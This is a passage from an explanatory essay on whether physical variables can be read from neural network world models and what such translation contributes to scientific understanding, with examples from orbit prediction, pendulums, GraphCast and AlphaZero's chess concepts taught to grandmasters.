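Any layer that holds both positions and the prediction also holds the acceleration, as a weighted sum of the three. The high R² could come from this arithmetic, even if the network does not calculate the force separately. The simulations used the same gravitational pull for every star, so they test how the force depends on distance but not on mass.

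In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to the fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network fixed and fitted a linear probe to one layer. On 50 new test sets, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data all had the same star mass, and training on them weakened the network's representation of speed and distance. Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. In simulations of a supernova that no network predicted well, a probe on fixed activations estimated the energy with an average error of 140%. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18% because the network learned the task afresh.

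These results qualify the finding of Vafa and colleagues but don't overturn it. The force is readable, though with an average error of 24.5%. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted is 1/r² plus a remainder, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. Vafa and colleagues were testing whether a network relies on the force when it learns something new, and a network can contain a rough force without relying on it in this way. An intervention would test more directly whether the network uses the force. If it does, strengthening the force in the activations should bend the predicted orbit towards the star.

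### Do separately trained networks agree?

If physical variables were the natural way to predict a system, separately trained networks might all arrive at them. The orbit networks did not, since the number of past positions changed what was easiest to read. Internò and colleagues also trained four kinds of network on the same simulations of a red supergiant star and tried to read its internal energy from each:

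| Network | Prediction error | Error in the energy read by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| UNetConvNext | 0.02 | 18% |
| Classic U-Net | 0.09 | 26% |
| Fourier neural operator (FNO) | 0.05 | 95% |
| TFNO, a variant of it | 0.04 | 93% |

The first row fits the expectation of Internò and colleagues that a network that predicts well will have readable physics. The last two networks do not fit it, because they predicted better than the classic U-Net, yet a linear probe could hardly find the energy in them.

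Even one network doesn't yield a single set of features. Liu, Li and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the same GraphCast layer from different random starts. The individual features differed between runs, and the best feature for cyclone position had an F1 score that ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. The overall structure recurred, with each cyclone property spread over several features and some overlap between position and pressure pattern. Claims about this structure are therefore safer than claims about one numbered feature.

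A more general way to compare two networks is to build a map between them. Bertalan, Dietrich and Kevrekidis (2020), in *Transformations between deep neural networks*, treat each neuron as a measurement of the input. If the inputs have intrinsic dimension d, 2d + 1 typical measurements are enough to identify them, by Whitney's theorem. For inputs on a line, a neuron that computes x(x − 0.6) gives −0.05 at both x = 0.1 and x = 0.5, so it can't distinguish the two. Three neurons with different constants in place of 0.6 can, although two are enough in this case.

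Their method has four steps:

1. Choose at least 2d + 1 neurons from each network.
2. Measure how much the neurons stretch small neighbourhoods of inputs, and correct the distances between data points accordingly. If a neuron triples small differences, the correction divides them by three.
3. Apply diffusion maps to the corrected distances. The coordinates from the two networks should then differ only by a rotation or reflection, which a few shared measurements can determine.
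4. Go from the first network's neurons to its coordinates, rotate, and go back to the second network's neurons.

Bertalan and colleagues demonstrated this on pairs of networks, including two autoencoders for images of a rotating horse. No map between two networks exists if a layer in one is too narrow and merges inputs that the other keeps apart.

They are generous in describing a successful map as a sign that two networks have learned the same thing. Their argument covers any two networks whose neurons still identify every input, even if the networks were trained for different tasks. In that case, the map shows only that neither network has lost information about the inputs. Showing that they organise this information in the same way requires restricting the map, usually to an affine one.

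### When affine agreement makes single units match

An affine map can still mix all the units of a layer, except under certain conditions, as Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory*. Their theory comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare artificial networks with recordings from the brain. The name refers to the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it.

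Suppose a layer of network A computes z₁ and z₂, sets negative values to zero and passes weighted sums of the results to the next layer. Network B does the same with (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2, which differ from A's values only by a rotation. If z₂ stays at 1 while z₁ increases from −2 to 2, the values in A's next layer change slope at z₁ = 0, and those in B's change slope at z₁ = −1 and z₁ = 1. An affine map can stretch, mix and shift these values, but it can't move a change of slope to another input. Therefore no affine map turns A's next layer into B's.

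The theorem follows from this. If two networks agree up to an affine map at two successive layers, every unit of A used for the task must match a unit of B up to scale. A unit is used if it is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and has a non-zero weight in the next layer. If every network of that design needs at least m used units in a layer of width d to solve the task, at least a fraction m/d of A's units must match units of B. For example, if the task needs 384 units in a layer of 512, at least 75% must match.

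Yamins and Nayebi call their second result zippering. If two networks solve a hard enough task with as few units as possible, affine agreement at the last layer alone implies affine agreement at the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi also give versions of both theorems for approximate agreement.

The theorem applies only under strict conditions, including that the network uses as few units as its task allows, which nobody has shown for networks like GraphCast. It also doesn't apply to the bottleneck of an ordinary autoencoder if the decoder begins with a weighted sum, because that sum can undo any rotation of the bottleneck variables before the first nonlinearity.

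### Why agreement is not enough

If separately trained networks develop the same variables, their random starting weights probably don't explain the match, but something else they share could. Two copies of GraphCast trained separately on the same mesh might both develop the feature tied to mesh points. Both would also be trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which the central pressures of Gu and Last's seven cyclones are more than 40 hPa too high. The two copies could therefore give the same central pressure for a storm and both be wrong.

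The contravariance theorems match the units of one network to those of another, not to measured quantities, so they don't show that the units represent physical variables. Two networks trained on data from a weight on a spring could both have a unit that computes y + x³ instead of the velocity y, and those two units would match exactly.

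## Does translating a model's variables amount to understanding it?

People who say they understand a model usually mean more than that they can name its variables. They may also be able to write the law that links the variables, explain why the law holds, or say where the model will fail, all of which are separate abilities. A two-way map can only identify the variables, for example as an angle or a frequency, and give researchers a way to compare the learned law with known ones.

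A ball swinging on a string of length ℓ shows the difference. Suppose a map has identified the two numbers in a bottleneck as the angle θ and the angular velocity ω, and the translated law reads dω/dt = −(g/ℓ) sin θ. The reason for this law lies in the forces on the ball. Gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of mg sin θ, where m is its mass. The string pulls only towards the pivot, with a tension of

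m(ℓω² + g cos θ).

If the ball rises above the pivot and moves too slowly, the formula gives a negative tension. A string cannot push, so this means that the string has gone slack and the ball is falling freely. The law for θ and ω then no longer applies, but this cannot be seen from the law, because it does not include the tension. A model trained on small swings could have the right variables and law and still be wrong about a large swing.

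People can also know where a model fails without being able to explain its law. Kemeth and colleagues expected their networks to fail in states unlike the training data, so after every prediction step they kept only the part of the predicted state that fitted the main patterns in those data. They didn't need to know what the learned coordinate meant to do this.

### A correct name with a misleading law

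Let s = h(z) be the map from learned variables z to physical variables s, and let dz/dt = f(z) be the learned law. If physicists already have a law ds/dt = F(s), the chain rule gives the difference between the two:

r = Dh(z) f(z) − F(h(z)).

For a pendulum, an extra term of −0.1ω in the equation for dω/dt would look like friction that the textbook law left out. Without the map, the term could come from the choice of coordinates, like the spring's apparent friction.

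The comparison needs a known law and covers only the states in the data. A researcher who has only the learned law can mistake how the parts of a system interact, as the coupled oscillators of Kemeth and colleagues show. The researchers could name their coordinate, the intrinsic frequency, but the law remained a neural network, which had about 28,000 adjustable weights in their shuffled-field experiment. In the learned law, each oscillator responds to others with similar frequencies, whereas in the simulated system it responds to the average of all of them.

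Kemeth and colleagues discuss this apparent contradiction and describe the learned law as a compact description of the long-term behaviour, not "the true physics". It works because the oscillators soon settle into a small family of arrangements, in which the states of the rest can be inferred from a few neighbouring ones. If an experimenter suddenly pushed all the oscillators at the high-frequency end, the average in the simulated system would change and affect every oscillator at once. Under the learned law, mainly the neighbours would respond at first. A researcher who trusted the law because its coordinate had a clear meaning would therefore be wrong about both the mechanism and the effect of the push.

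### Is physical meaning the right standard?

Two good reasons support Rowan and Doostan's demand that an interpretable model rest on physical principles. People can check predictions about physical variables by measuring those variables. And a discovery about a pendulum's angle, unlike one about z₁, connects with what is known about gravity, energy and friction.

But ideas about what makes physical sense have changed over time. In the 17th century, Christiaan Huygens could follow Newton's mathematics but found attraction at a distance absurd. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin's test of understanding a subject was whether one could build a mechanical model of it, which quantum mechanics fails. Physical inputs aren't enough for understanding either, since the phosphorylation formulas contained only rate constants and still explained almost nothing.

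In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2002) reject a single standard of understanding for all of science. They criticise the view that understanding always means knowing causes and mechanisms, and the view that it always means bringing many phenomena under a few laws. In their account, whether a theory is intelligible depends on the context, including the skills of the scientists who use it. According to a review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, the later version of their criterion is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation.

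Someone who knows the pendulum equation can tell at a glance that a longer pendulum swings more slowly and that the hanging position is stable. The criterion applies to a theory "in one or more of its representations", so translation can contribute to understanding. For the spring, a two-way map can replace the misleading equations in u and v with equations in x and y, from which a physicist can see immediately that the motion repeats for ever. But if the translated law is still a network with thousands of weights, a physicist has to run it to find out what it predicts.

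One objection is that people can become skilled at using a false theory. Ancient astronomers, for example, predicted the planets' positions quite well with circles centred near the Earth. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, does not consider this fatal. He defines understanding a phenomenon as being able to use a theory to predict how it behaves, and argues that the theory must be intelligible but need not be true. If it had to be true, physicists could learn nothing from idealisations such as a frictionless pendulum. He does require an explanation to fit the evidence and be consistent.

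*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* sets a higher standard for scientific understanding, requiring that a scientist be able to explain something to others as well as predict or handle it successfully. An experienced glassblower may know when the glass is ready to shape without being able to explain how they know. By this standard, a learned variable that people can use but not describe would give them practical skill but not yet scientific understanding.

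### Could understanding arise in learned coordinates?

Kemeth and colleagues ask whether a "different understanding" might arise in learned coordinates, as it does when physicists describe a system in Fourier space. Heat in a metal rod is the classic example. The temperature u at position x obeys

∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x²,

where D measures how well the rod spreads heat. Joseph Fourier wrote the temperature as a sum of waves. A wave that varies as sin kx, where a larger k means a finer pattern, has an amplitude a that obeys

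da/dt = −Dk²a.

Each wave now fades independently, and a pattern ten times finer fades a hundred times faster. This explains why sharp differences in temperature disappear first. A thermometer at a single point can't measure the amplitude a, but physicists and engineers now routinely reason with such amplitudes. So a description can be unfamiliar at first and still give more insight than the original.

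But Fourier's waves have two advantages over most learned variables. A fixed formula defines them, so two laboratories with the same rod get the same amplitudes, and each amplitude follows its own simple equation. An autoencoder's variables usually have neither. Researchers could get the same variables in every laboratory by publishing one trained encoder and agreeing to use it. Those variables would be arbitrary, but early thermometers also had arbitrary scales, and people found useful regularities with them long before anyone could explain temperature. To get variables with simple equations, researchers would need some of the training methods described earlier.

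Kemeth and colleagues leave their question open. Their own coordinate doesn't settle it, because it turned out to be a relabelled frequency.

### Are the familiar variables the wrong ones?

Hod Lipson, who led the pendulum-video study with Qiang Du, goes further and suggests in a Columbia Engineering press statement that some phenomena may seem complex only because scientists are using "the wrong set of variables". Newton could formulate the law of motion only after others had precisely defined velocity and acceleration, and scientists needed the concepts of temperature and pressure before they could formulate the laws of thermodynamics. Du asks which other laws scientists are missing because they lack the right variables.

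The historical argument is sound. Entropy shows how a useful variable can be missing from a familiar list. The heat that a gas absorbs between two states depends on the route, so heat is not a state variable. For one mole of an ideal gas heated slowly, a small amount of heat is

δQ = C dT + RT dV/V,

where T is the temperature, V the volume, C the heat capacity and R the gas constant. Dividing by T gives C dT/T + R dV/V. If C is constant, this adds up to the change in C ln T + R ln V, whatever the route. Rudolf Clausius named this new quantity entropy in 1865. It counts as a physical variable today because people can determine it from measurements and it appears in general laws.

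The press statement also presents the differences between training runs as evidence that there are other ways to describe the universe and that the usual choices may not be perfect. Only the first claim follows, because restarting the training would produce different variables even if the familiar ones were the best possible. The double pendulum's unmatched variables also prove only that other descriptions exist.

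A new set of variables shows that the familiar ones are the wrong choice only if it performs better, for example by predicting more accurately with the same number of variables. For alanine dipeptide, the usual pair of angles was a poor choice and the oxygen atom's height performed better, but that height is also a physical variable.

In later work, Zhang and colleagues, including Lipson, call interpretable variables essential for a deeper understanding of a system, so they do not treat unfamiliarity as an advantage either.

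### Does the network itself have to be understood?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people may need to know little about how a model works to understand the phenomenon it describes.

Sullivan starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the board ends up segregated. The model shows how mild preferences could divide a city, but showing that they did requires evidence about real residents. She calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Knowing whether the model ran on a computer or a checkerboard, or how each coin moved, would not reduce it.

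She then compares three neural networks:

- Deep Patient learned to predict 78 medical conditions from the records of about 700,000 patients. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
- A second network recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is strong.
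- A third network judged sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five pictures of each person, it labelled 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women correctly. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also responded to grooming and to how people posed.

Sullivan argues that the three networks are equally opaque, but that the skin-cancer network provides the most understanding and the dating-site network the least. The difference in understanding must therefore come from the strength of the link.

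The comparison shows that the link matters, but it cannot show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are equally opaque. They would rank in the same order even if understanding required both a strong link and a transparent model. Sullivan's argument from Schelling's model is better, because the hidden details there are irrelevant. But everyone knows the rule that moves the coins in that model, and that rule provides the explanation.

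Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak notion of understanding. If understanding means being able to explain a phenomenon, they argue, then not understanding the network does limit what people can learn from it. This seems right for Deep Patient. Researchers could test Schelling's idea by asking residents about their preferences, because those preferences are explicit in his model. With Deep Patient, they would first have to find out what its disease predictions are based on.

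Translating a model's variables helps with one kind of opacity, not knowing what the network has learned, but it doesn't explain how training produced it. Naming the variables also doesn't establish that the model has learned the real dependence between them. The law learned for the oscillators, for example, has a clear coordinate and predicts accurately, but in Sullivan's terms it remains a possible explanation until someone tests the local dependence, for instance by pushing the oscillators at one end.

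A network's opacity hardly matters in some research. The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that scientists often use a network only to find a promising idea, which they then justify by other means. The oxygen atom's height is an example, since researchers no longer needed the network that led them to it. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner also accept that networks are hard to understand, but they see no fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding in neuroscience.

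### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

Chess offers a way to test whether people can learn a network's variable that is useful but matches no existing term. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that in another strong chess network, early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. Low accuracy alone does not show that the deeper layers contain new concepts.

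Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts directly. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations and searched for candidates in four steps:

1. Choose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, prefer different moves.
2. Compare AlphaZero's planned sequence of moves with an inferior one. Find a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, along which the activations are consistently higher for the better plan. (For plans that avoid something, they are lower.)
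3. Collect other positions where the same direction separates good plans from bad ones, and use them to train an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chooses the right move in them. Keep the concept if this "student" improves on unseen examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. Try to rebuild v from the main patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from those in human games. Keep it only if AlphaZero's patterns always work better. This removed another 27.1% of the rest.

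The last step shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, not that no player has ever thought of it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, then took part in the experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

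| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If every change is a whole number of puzzles, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, rather than the seven times implied by the reported figures. This is still reasonable evidence of improvement.

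It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues note that the examples may simply have encouraged them to look for stranger moves. To check for general improvement in the student network, the researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped less than the concept examples. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so the experiment cannot show whether the players learned a particular concept or got used to AlphaZero's style.

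One puzzle shows why the concepts are hard to name. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. In the main line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the king is weakened. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from none of four to two of four. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the concept's examples have in common. Their description, which mentions exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, would fit much of ordinary chess.

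The grandmasters may have gained some understanding by de Regt's criterion, because they could anticipate AlphaZero's choices more often without doing all its calculations. Neither they nor the researchers could yet explain the concept to others, so they had not understood it by that stricter standard.

Researchers could run a similar experiment with the lava lamp by showing people short clips along with the value of one learned variable, then asking them to estimate the value for new clips. A control group would see values from a variable with no role in prediction. If only the first group improved, people would have learned to recognise something the model uses, and they could start looking for a way to measure it without the network.
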